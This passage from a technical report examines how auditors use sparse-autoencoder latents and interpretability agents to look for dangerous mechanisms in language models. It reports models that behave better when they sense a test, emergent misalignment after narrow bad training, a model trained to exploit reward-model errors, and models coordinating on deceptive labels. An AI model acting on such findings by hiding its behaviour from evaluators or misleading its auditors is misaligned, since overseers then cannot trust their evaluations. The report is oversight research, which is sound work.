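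Treating a label as evidence of what a latent means is riskier. If a latent labelled "deception" activates while a model is answering a question, the auditor may conclude that the model is being deceptive. That conclusion could be wrong if the label is too broad or describes a neighbouring concept, and a high score on random passages does little to rule out either error. Before relying on such a label, the auditor should run at least the tests of specificity and output effects from the standard for an in-depth investigation. This means testing the label on near misses, such as honest discussions of lying, and then changing the latent's activity to see how the model's output changes.

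Labels are weakest as evidence that a dictionary contains nothing dangerous, because then almost any omission matters. Suppose an auditor reads all 12 million labels, and each dangerous latent has a 32% chance of a label that hides the danger, as the SPAR figures might suggest. If there is only one dangerous latent, the auditor has about a one in three chance of missing it. If there are ten and the errors are independent, the auditor will almost certainly find at least one, but has a 98% chance of missing at least one other.

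That is far better than random sampling, which would need millions of in-depth investigations to do as well if only one latent were dangerous. But the 32% comes from ordinary latents. A dangerous latent might well be harder to label, since it could activate rarely or matter mainly for its effect on output. The errors might also be correlated, because one model would probably make the same kind of mistake on similar latents. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, so an auditor also needs some reason to trust the model that wrote the labels.

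Even accurate labels would not reveal which latents have poor sensitivity.

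## Choosing latents by their relevance to safety

An auditor who can investigate only a few dozen latents would normally choose ones that seem relevant to safety. In this process, called triage, the auditor runs a quick test on many latents and investigates the few that stand out. What the auditor can conclude about the remaining latents depends on the test's recall, the share of relevant latents that it finds.

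### Choosing latents by when they are active

The simplest test is to run the model on one prompt and look at the most active latents. When Templeton and colleagues did this for the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the latent for the bridge was the most active. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

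The researchers also studied a false answer, using a single prompt. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it said that it had. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set this latent to twice its highest observed activity, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things.

Many of the most active latents on any prompt concern punctuation, syntax or single words. An auditor can remove most of these by keeping only latents that are active on every prompt about a concept but not on similar prompts without it. For example, Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself and dropped latents that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts.

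Once an auditor has found one relevant latent, its nearest neighbours, the latents with the most similar directions, are worth checking too. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while one for Lake Tahoe is further away. Checking neighbours is a good way to find related latents when the dictionary has split a concept into several, but it can't reveal a kind of danger that the auditor has no example of.

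Searching the labels covers the whole dictionary, including latents that none of the auditor's prompts activate. It fails when a label is wrong or incomplete, as was true of more than a third of the 50 labels checked by hand.

Auditors can also compare two versions of a model, such as those from before and after a stage of training. They run both versions on the same text, average each latent's activity, and rank the latents by how much the average changed. A large advantage over the other methods is that auditors don't need to guess which concept matters. But a latent whose average activity didn't change will rank low, even if it contributes to bad behaviour in both versions.

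### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

None of these methods measures whether a latent affects what the model does. Attribution estimates this directly. For latent i, it is:

fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

A latent's score is its activity multiplied by its influence per unit of activity, which is calculated from its direction dᵢ and the gradient g of the output. A latent with activity 6 and influence 0.1 scores 0.6, while one with activity 1 and influence 2 scores 2. A single gradient is enough to score every latent on a prompt.

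Templeton and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", measuring how much each latent made the model favour "Sacramento" over "Albany". To get the answer, the model has to connect Bryant to Los Angeles and then to California. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California ranked only 70th and 97th by activity on the prompt, so an auditor reading down the list would probably have stopped before reaching them.

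The researchers then ablated every active latent to measure its actual effect. Eight of the ten latents ranked highest by attribution were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with three of the ten most active. The researchers called this a "somewhat cherry-picked example". On some other prompts, attribution mostly picked out latents representing the input or output words, perhaps because the interesting computation happened in other layers.

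Guo and colleagues provide broader evidence, from four models, that attribution is better than statistical association at choosing which latent to steer. They made 28 comparisons among latents that a statistical method had already selected. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of them, and the statistical method's own score did so in three.

They also proved that more data about activity would not generally close this gap. Two models could give the same outputs on every prompt in a dataset but respond differently when their activations are pushed in a direction that none of those prompts covers. Steering often pushes activations in such directions, so an auditor can't determine its effect from records of activations and outputs, but one with access to the model can compute the gradient instead.

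Guo and colleagues found that attribution nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly when they steered a latent by as much as its highest observed activity. At five times that amount, the predicted size of the effect was very inaccurate for most latents. Many of the best-known steering results, including Claude describing itself as a bridge, used changes at least this large. The tasks Guo and colleagues used, such as capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic, are also much easier to specify than deception.

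In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tested the method on an OpenAI model that had learned to give bad health advice and sometimes gave malicious answers on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour than the top 100 ranked by change in activity. The method also needs only one model, whereas ranking by change in activity requires an earlier or better-behaved version for comparison.

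An auditor may also find several latents that look the same and need to know which one matters. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two latents that are both active on the word "green". Suppressing one changed Claude's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second latent connects to later latents for writing colours as codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second latent, the model gave the code for blue.

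One test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which had a steering effect on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A ranking scored 0 if the latent with the effect came first and 1 if it came last, so guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.355 when it was also given the output tokens each latent makes more likely and the later latents it connects to. In a group of five, that improvement would move the latent with the effect from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4.

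This is a small improvement from a preliminary experiment, and steering all five candidates would have been more reliable. The low score for activating texts alone matters more for triage, because labels are usually based on those texts. When latents look alike, using the texts to identify which one affects a given answer is barely better than guessing.

### Finding an objective that the auditors did not know

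In a 2025 auditing game led by Samuel Marks, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. This is encouraging because nobody told the teams what to look for, but they combined several methods, so their success is only weak evidence of the recall of any one way of choosing latents.

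### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes each selection step much more clearly. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.

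They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the bad training and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They steered the original model with each one and had another model grade the answers. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then studied the ten strongest, about one in every 210,000 latents in the dictionary.

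The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. An auditor watching this latent would have had a warning that the behavioural test did not provide.

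Investigating the ten latents at 10 hours each would take 100 hours, compared with up to 10,500 person-years for the whole dictionary. But the auditors already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it. Wang and colleagues point out that the retraining was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among those that changed most.

The researchers tested part of this advantage by repeating the first step with text from the training datasets instead of the 44 prompts. Of the ten relevant latents they already knew about, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, four more were in the top 1,000, and two were in neither. The new ranking therefore recalled 40% of the known latents at 100 and 80% at 1,000, but the number of relevant latents that both rankings missed is unknown.

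The researchers had ranked latents by how much their activity rose, which excluded those whose activity fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Restoring activity in the latent with the largest drop brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the badly trained models, with very few incoherent answers. This latent is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply and seems to represent the model's usual helpful character. An auditor looking only for dangerous latents that had become more active would have missed this protective one.

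### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit in which researchers compared a version of the model from partway through training with the final one, rather than starting from one known misbehaviour. The SAE came from one middle layer. The card doesn't give the size of the dictionary, but some latents have index numbers above a million, so it presumably had at least that many.

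The researchers ranked latents by how much their activity had increased on several sets of prompts, including ones that tempt the model to misbehave. Many of the top ten for each set were plainly about formatting, such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". But several concerned fake or fictional content, which suggested that the model had become more inclined to treat these situations as tests. The model also said more often that it was being tested.

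To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers selected ten latents, four from the rankings and six by other means. They added four directions made by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed each of the fourteen in turn on 100 test prompts.

Without suppression, the model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen latents made it say this less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents with the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the result wasn't just due to disrupting the model.

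The effect varied a lot between tests. On prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, but on prompts about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached without suppression. Using only ten latents and four extra directions, the audit showed that Anthropic's tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic has since reported that statements about being tested are more common in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

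### Why a deception latent doesn't show a deceptive model

Any large dictionary will probably contain latents for deception, because a model needs them to follow the plot of a novel or recognise a scam. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for treacherous turns, but it also activates on complaints about companies that change their behaviour after a takeover. They note that a model could use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

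Steering gives stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for secrecy to five times its highest observed activity, the model's private notes included a plan to lie to the user. The latent can therefore produce deception when forced far above its normal range, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does so in ordinary use.

To show that a model uses a latent to deceive people, an auditor would have to find the model deceiving someone while the latent was active at its normal strength. The auditor would also have to show that the latent was less active in similar honest conversations and that ablating it made the deception less likely.

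Anthropic ran a similar check for evaluation awareness, collecting 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and testing whether the activity of the four top-ranked latents predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour only weakly better than chance. They probably play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but a much smaller one than the steering results alone might suggest.

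### Relevant latents with harmless labels

The opposite mistake, dismissing a relevant latent because of its label, is harder to notice because the auditor never sees the evidence against that decision. Among the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, one had the description "mixed-genre textual corpus" and another "English first-person reflective prose and dialogue". Searching the descriptions for "toxic", "harmful", "unethical" or "deceptive" would find only two of the ten latents.

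In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study, the latent with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on long political arguments about policy and government. Steering with it produced violent and extreme rhetoric and increased misalignment by 53%. It also had the strongest effect in making a model endorse a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. An auditor reading a label about political argument would have had little reason to investigate it.

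These labels reasonably described the text that activated the latents. But a latent can be active on one kind of text because of the text's tone or speaker, and the same tone can be dangerous in an assistant's answer. Wang and colleagues note that many of their ten latents seemed to track a property of a whole passage, and were active on individual tokens that had no obvious connection to that property.

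Despite this, researchers still use labels to make the final selection. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 latents whose activity rose most in each subject area and the 200 whose activity fell most, then selects from these by hand. It favours labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and mockery for latents that became more active, and labels about refusals and empathy for those that became less active. This is a sensible way to save work if the aim is to find some latents that matter, but it would probably have rejected the latent for political arguments.

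An auditor could reduce this problem by searching each latent's label and the output tokens it favours. In the GPT-4o study, the tokens favoured by a latent for fan fiction included "punish" and "sinister", and the tokens favoured by a latent for "what not to do" included "misuse" and "dishonest". Running the causal test before reading any labels, as Wang and colleagues did with their 1,000 latents, would be safer still.

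### From 12 million latents to 30

Suppose an auditor applies triage to the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million live latents:

| Step | Latents remaining | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all live latents | 12 million | None |
| Search the labels | 10,000 | 14 hours to skim the results at 5 seconds each |
| Steer and ablate automatically | 300 | Mostly computing time |
| Choose the most concerning and investigate them | 30 | 300 hours |

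The investigations would take one researcher seven or eight weeks, compared with 60,000 person-years for the whole dictionary. The causal tests steer each of 10,000 latents on 44 prompts, which produces 440,000 answers for a model to grade. Testing all 12 million latents would produce 528 million answers, so the auditor first needs a step that takes less computing.

Each step loses some of the relevant latents, and the losses compound. If the label search, the causal tests and the final choice each keep 80% of them, about 51% reach the investigation. If the label search keeps 20%, as in the GPT-4o example, about 13% do.

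Even 13% can be enough to find a problem. If ten latents contribute to some dangerous behaviour and each has an independent 13% chance of reaching the final 30, the chance that at least one does is about 75%. If the auditor spent the same 300 hours on 30 latents chosen at random, the chance of including any of the ten would be 0.0025%. Finding one relevant latent may also lead the auditor to the others, through its neighbours or the prompts that activate it.

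The auditor could still have missed most of the relevant latents, and the results would not show it. Someone has to examine the latents rejected in triage to find out.

### Checking the rejected latents

Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of emails for the ones they must hand over to the other side in a lawsuit. They use a check called an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines the test's sample as a random selection of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share in all of those documents.

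Courts can require such a check. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiff had produced all the relevant emails. A court-appointed official worked with them on an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of the search and run an elusion test. The test had to sample both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

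An auditor could check the label search by drawing 3,000 random latents from the 11.99 million it rejected. Suppose the auditor's test recognises every relevant latent, and the auditor finds none in the sample. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the rejected latents could still be relevant, so the search might have missed as many as 12,000. Investigating the sample in depth would take 15 person-years, 100 times as long as investigating the 30 latents.

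A lawyer could conclude much more from the same sample. Suppose a search finds 8,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000. If a sample of 3,000 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, the search has probably missed fewer than 90, so its recall is at least 98.9%. If 20 of the auditor's 30 latents are relevant and the search might have missed 12,000, the auditor can conclude only that recall is at least 0.2%. The check works well in law because relevant documents are often common and the set of discarded documents is much smaller.

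Checking rejected latents can still help catch a badly designed search. If the search had missed 120,000 relevant latents, the sample would contain about 30 of them, and examining these could show which words the auditor should have searched for. But if the search had missed only ten, the auditor would need about 3.1 million draws to be reasonably sure of finding one.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewers can be biased when they know that every document they are reviewing has already been rejected. An auditor could avoid this bias by mixing the rejected latents with some that the search selected, without telling the investigators which are which.

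Automatic steering would make it practical to test much larger samples. If 300,000 latents were tested with no positive results, the upper limit on missed latents would fall from 12,000 to about 120. This limit would hold only for a perfect test, and steering would be far from perfect because it would detect only the kinds of misbehaviour that the prompts and grader covered.

Failing to find a latent for a dangerous property is far from enough to show that a model lacks that property. Anthropic reported that its comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with the earlier version turned up no latents for deception or secrecy, but cautioned that the experiments were "far from airtight". The comparison could have missed a latent for concealment that was just as active in the earlier version, was inactive on all the test prompts, or had a harmless label. The result is evidence against a large, recent increase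 in the activity of latents clearly related to deception on those prompts, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

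## Whether AI agents can carry out the in-depth investigations

If AI agents could investigate latents to the same standard as researchers, a full audit would be limited by computing time instead of researcher time, and an auditor could skip triage and investigate the whole dictionary. Several groups have built agents for this work since 2025.

Most short labels come from one-pass labellers, which stop after writing a description. An agent works more like the researchers who studied the code-error latent. It proposes a description, writes texts that should activate the latent and near misses that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the description when the results don't match it. Some agents also steer the latent to see how it affects the output.

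### Testing a description on new text

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, divide this work into four roles, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5:

1. An explainer reads the ten passages with the strongest activity and proposes four descriptions.
2. A designer writes a text for each description that should activate the latent if the description is right.
3. An analyser compares the latent's actual activity with the prediction. SAGE then accepts the description, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
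4. A reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient, asks for more tests if it isn't, and combines the accepted descriptions.

Neuronpedia's label for one latent in the model Qwen3-4B described negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten latents from each of four layers in three open models. Another language model wrote new sentences from each latent's description, and the researchers counted how many activated the latent to at least half its highest observed level. Averaged over the twelve layers, this share rose from 30% with Neuronpedia's labels to 59% with SAGE's. A second test used the descriptions to predict activity on held-out passages, and the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The first test is very similar to how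 SAGE investigates a latent, so the second is probably a better guide to how much SAGE improves on Neuronpedia's labels. SAGE does no steering, so it can't show how a latent affects the output.

### Testing the output as well

DAFI, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write three descriptions of each latent. The input description covers what activates the latent, the output description covers what the latent makes the model more likely to write, and the functional description connects the two. In the paper's example, a latent is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to turn mentions of cats into affectionate language.

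DAFI starts from Neuronpedia's examples, or tries every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template such as "The ___". It writes an input description and tests it on new prompts. It then steers the latent in passages where the latent is already active, records the 30 tokens that gain most and the 30 that lose most, and writes an output description. Last, it writes the functional description, which a language model judges. If any part fails, the agent diagnoses the problem, changes as little as possible and reruns only the affected steps, for up to ten rounds. It keeps the best round and saves successful repairs as written advice, called "skills", for later latents.

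Each description has its own score. For the input description, let A be the share of matching prompts that activate the latent and B the share of near misses that don't:

Input score = 2AB / (A + B)

A description with an A of 1 and a B of 0.6 has a score of 0.75. It would fail because A and B must each be at least 0.8.

The output score is:

Output score = (R − L) / T

The score is (R − L)/T, where T is the total increase across the tokens that steering raises, R is the part of that increase on tokens that fit the description, and L is the total decrease on tokens that fit the description. Suppose steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whisker" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader description "adjectives" also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both descriptions pass, since a score of 0.5 is enough.

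For the functional description, the judge gives 1 to 5 points for how well the evidence supports the connection, and 4 points pass.

### DAFI's results

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which ran on the same DeepSeek model with no budget limit.

| Agent | Latents tested | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per latent |
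|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | not tested | not tested | 0.796 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.758 million |

On 50 held-out latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI passed all three tests for 58.0% without saved skills and for 92.0% with the skills it had saved while practising on 120 other latents. Most of the gain came from the first 20 practice latents. Across all 250 latents in the study, including those 50, the pass rate was 80%.

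The skills were less effective on a different model. With the Gemma skills, DAFI's scores on 100 latents from Qwen3-1.7B averaged 80.5% for input and 49.0% for output, the latter just under the pass mark. An auditor of a new frontier model would presumably also see lower scores at first.

Among 215 latents whose input and output descriptions both passed, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. The two meanings were usually related, as with a latent that was active on tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In 7% of the latents, the researchers found no connection, as with one that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". "Same" and "related" meanings are hard to tell apart, and two human raters chose the same category for only 70% of the latents they compared. Still, an auditor who knew only that a latent was active on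 the word "alone" would not have guessed that it promoted "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

Because a language model awards the functional score, Liu and colleagues checked it against human judgement. Two of the paper's authors rated the functional descriptions of 40 latents without seeing the scores. Their pass decisions agreed with the system's on 95.0% and 92.5% of the latents. A second AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 80.4% of the functional decisions and 87.1% of the output decisions. This agreement suggests that the score reflects what a careful reader finds plausible. However, all these judges assessed evidence that the agent had collected, so they couldn't spot an exception it never tested.

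### Which of the five claims the agents test

DAFI tests versions of the three claims that an auditor needs. The matching prompts test sensitivity, the near misses test specificity, and the steering experiments test effects on output. DAFI doesn't include searches for an equivalent neuron or a similar latent in a second model, but an auditor could skip both.

But the tests are small. The published averages are consistent with five matching prompts and five near misses per latent, so a description apparently passes if it gets at least four out of five right on each. A description that is right about only 60% of matching prompts would get at least four of the five right by luck about a third of the time. Given three rounds with fresh prompts, close to DAFI's average, it would do so at least once about 70% of the time. DAFI also picks its best round using the same scores the paper reports, which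 makes the published figures somewhat too high. When Liu and colleagues raised the input pass mark from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of the 250 latents that passed fell from 80% to 49.6%.

Three rounds of testing use at most 30 test texts and 15 steering prompts, close to the 40 texts and 15 experiments in a person's 10-hour investigation. But DAFI skips the longest task in that investigation, judging hundreds of random passages on which the latent is active. Near misses are a poor substitute because the agent chooses them for their similarity to its description. If a latent for opening brackets is also active on a Hindi character, no near miss for "bracket" will reveal it.

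Testing the whole vocabulary partly makes up for this. One latent's 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly the English word "the", but the scan found that it was also active on Italian words such as "nella" and "nei", and on related forms in several other languages. Another latent was inactive on every token in the basic template, but when the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". A label based on the examples would have missed these findings. This method would probably still miss a second function that depends on a whole paragraph.

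DAFI's steering test is also limited, because it only raises a latent's activity and measures the change in the next token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a latent may predict sentiment, steer a model towards a sentiment, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each claim needs its own test. An auditor would still need ablation to find out whether the model relies on the latent. For a latent linked to deception, an auditor would also want to see whole answers.

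### Whether agents read their evidence correctly

An agent can run a good experiment and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the name of a concept and had them find the best latent for it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and could check any latent's activity on them.

Some of the investigative work was very good. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent about cats, it found a candidate that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tested "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that the candidate was strongly active on both, and correctly rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat".

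The same model did badly on Portuguese. It wrote matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for clinical symptoms and chose a latent with an activity of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. It dismissed this activity as negligible in its report. Both agents had collected the evidence they needed to reject the latents they chose.

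Across 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing latents that separate the concept from similar texts, and experts scored 98.9. On a test of how strongly steering the chosen latent brought the concept into the model's answers, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Some of the expert choices came from a public list of latents known to steer well, so this was a demanding comparison. Agents that scored higher on a general measure of AI ability also tended to score higher here, which suggests that newer models will close some of the gap.

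There is little evidence that revising a description makes it better. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a much cheaper system that tests each description on 12 matching texts and 12 controls. The paper compares a one-pass description of each latent with up to four revised ones. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revised ones would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revised description ranked first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with the weaker GPT-4o mini, so with GPT-4o mini the original description did better than chance.

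InterpAgent improved some descriptions. One latent was labeled as expressing knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. When the researchers asked for a latent about explosives, the agent found one, and suppressing it weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request without affecting its refusal of an unrelated one. This is useful audit work, though it rests on very few prompts.

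The SPAR agent described by Parkhamchuk and Payne scored no better than one-pass labels either, and in several runs it revised a correct description into a worse one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of improvement with an agent that investigated attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 14 tool calls per component, and its conclusions matched published ones about as often as those of a model that read a fixed set of results once.

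This may be because experiments help only with some latents, or because the scores don't reflect what the experiments reveal. Either way, an auditor can't assume an agent's description is right just because the agent tested it.

### The cost for 12 million latents

Agents are cheap enough that cost is no longer the main obstacle. The table applies the published costs to the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

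| Agent | Cost per latent | Cost for 12 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $73,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.12 | $1.5 million |
| SPAR agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $4.7 million to $20 million |
| DAFI | 0.758 million tokens | 9.1 trillion tokens |
| Claude Code without a budget limit | 13.3 million tokens | 160 trillion tokens |

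At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an audit would cost about $9 million with DAFI and about $160 million with Claude Code, compared with $12 billion by hand.

The agents are also fast. InterpAgent took just under three minutes per latent, so a thousand copies could get through the dictionary in about 25 days, soon enough to finish before a release.

These figures come from latents in small models, and they exclude the compute needed to run the model under investigation. That compute might be modest. If each latent needed 100 test texts of 50 tokens, the frontier model would process 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DAFI would use. But latents for abstract behaviour might need long conversations instead of short texts, and finding examples for rare latents requires a very large sample of text. A latent active on one token in 100 million would need about a billion tokens to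 produce ten examples, although one pass over that text would serve the whole dictionary.

An auditor could also test each latent more thoroughly. Ten times as much testing would raise DAFI's total to about 90 trillion tokens, which a large AI company could afford.

### The latents that agents can't explain

If agents did all the work reliably, the third premise of the argument against a full audit, that each investigation takes hours of human work, would be false. But at DAFI's best pass rate, 8% of latents would still fail, which is 960,000 latents in this dictionary. At 10 hours each, investigating them would take people 4,800 person-years, or about 270 years for a team of 18.

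The 8% is uncertain because it comes from four failures among 50 latents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, which would leave people with roughly 400,000 to 2.3 million latents to investigate. The 20% failure rate from the full set of 250 would leave them with 2.4 million, and the stricter input pass mark would leave them with about 6 million.

An auditor could try Claude Code, which uses more tokens per latent, on the 960,000 latents that DAFI failed on before giving any to people. At 13.3 million tokens each, this would take about 13 trillion tokens, not much more than the first pass over the whole dictionary. Claude Code succeeded on 19 of the 25 latents it tried. At that rate, 230,000 would remain, but it would probably do worse because the latents DAFI failed on would be harder than average.

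People would fail on some of the remaining latents too. For those, an auditor could at least test whether ablating them changes any behaviour that matters.

Latents that pass with wrong descriptions are a bigger problem. If 5% of the 11 million descriptions that pass were wrong in some important way, nothing would distinguish those roughly 550,000 from the rest, and people could check only a sample.

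### How people can check the agents

Kim and colleagues, writing in November 2026, warn that in most of these systems a language model both writes the descriptions and judges them, so its errors can go unnoticed. In their tool, DECODE, three language models describe each latent separately, and three tests score each description. An expert then labels a small set of latents as well explained or not, and a simple classifier trained on those labels labels the rest of the dictionary, which has 16,384 latents.

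The tool chooses what the expert looks at. It starts with typical cases, moves on to the ones the classifier is least sure about, and ends with cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. This is a sensible way to use a few hours of expert attention. However, the classifier's only inputs are summary figures, such as the scores and how far the three descriptions agree. If all three descriptions omit the same second function, the latent will look well explained, and the tool will probably never show it to the expert.

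The check is also only as reliable as the people doing it. Haklay and colleagues found that some published human explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent's agreement with a published explanation can also mislead, because the agent may have memorized it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their functions from memory. But its accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

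A better check would use randomly chosen latents with no published description. A researcher would investigate each one in depth without seeing the agent's description, and someone else would compare the two descriptions. Doing this for 300 latents would take the researcher a year and a half. If 8% of the agent's descriptions in that sample were wrong, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true error rate was between about 5% and 11%.

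A measured error rate like this is enough for some audits. An auditor looking for a problem can tolerate many wrong descriptions, because someone will investigate the suspicious latents before anyone acts on them. An auditor who wants to know whether training made a whole group of latents more active can allow for the known error rate. A human audit would also contain errors, at a rate nobody has measured.

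To rule out a rare danger, auditors need a different number, the share of dangerous latents that the agents would recognise. A random sample of 300 latents would almost certainly contain no dangerous ones, so it can't provide this number. Auditors could estimate it by training models with known hidden behaviours, finding the latents responsible, and counting how many the agents flag.

Suppose the agents flagged 90% of such latents. If a dictionary had a single dangerous latent, the auditor would have a 10% chance of missing it, compared with a one in three chance from reading labels. If the dictionary had ten and the errors were independent, the agents would almost certainly flag at least one, but they would have a 65% chance of missing at least one other.

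The agents would also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one harmless latent in 1,000, people would have to investigate 12,000 latents, which would take 60 person-years. That is a thousandth of the work in a full audit by hand, and a large organisation could do it. But the 90% figure would come from behaviours that researchers had planted, and a model's own dangerous latents might be harder to recognise.

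## What a fully investigated dictionary would still leave out

An auditor who investigated all 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary without making a mistake would understand the dictionary, but the dictionary only approximately describes one layer. The audit could still miss a dangerous mechanism that has no latent of its own, or one that depends on several latents that each look harmless alone.

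### Concepts without a latent

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as the London boroughs. They ran the model on a phrase naming each concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet write labels for them. A person then judged whether any label was specific to the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. An auditor reading that dictionary would have missed about 13 boroughs that the model knew. The true gap may be smaller, because the test looked at only five latents per borough and relied on automatic labels.

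The missing concepts were mostly rare ones. The researchers repeated the test with elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to give a concept seen once in a billion tokens an even chance, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary has.

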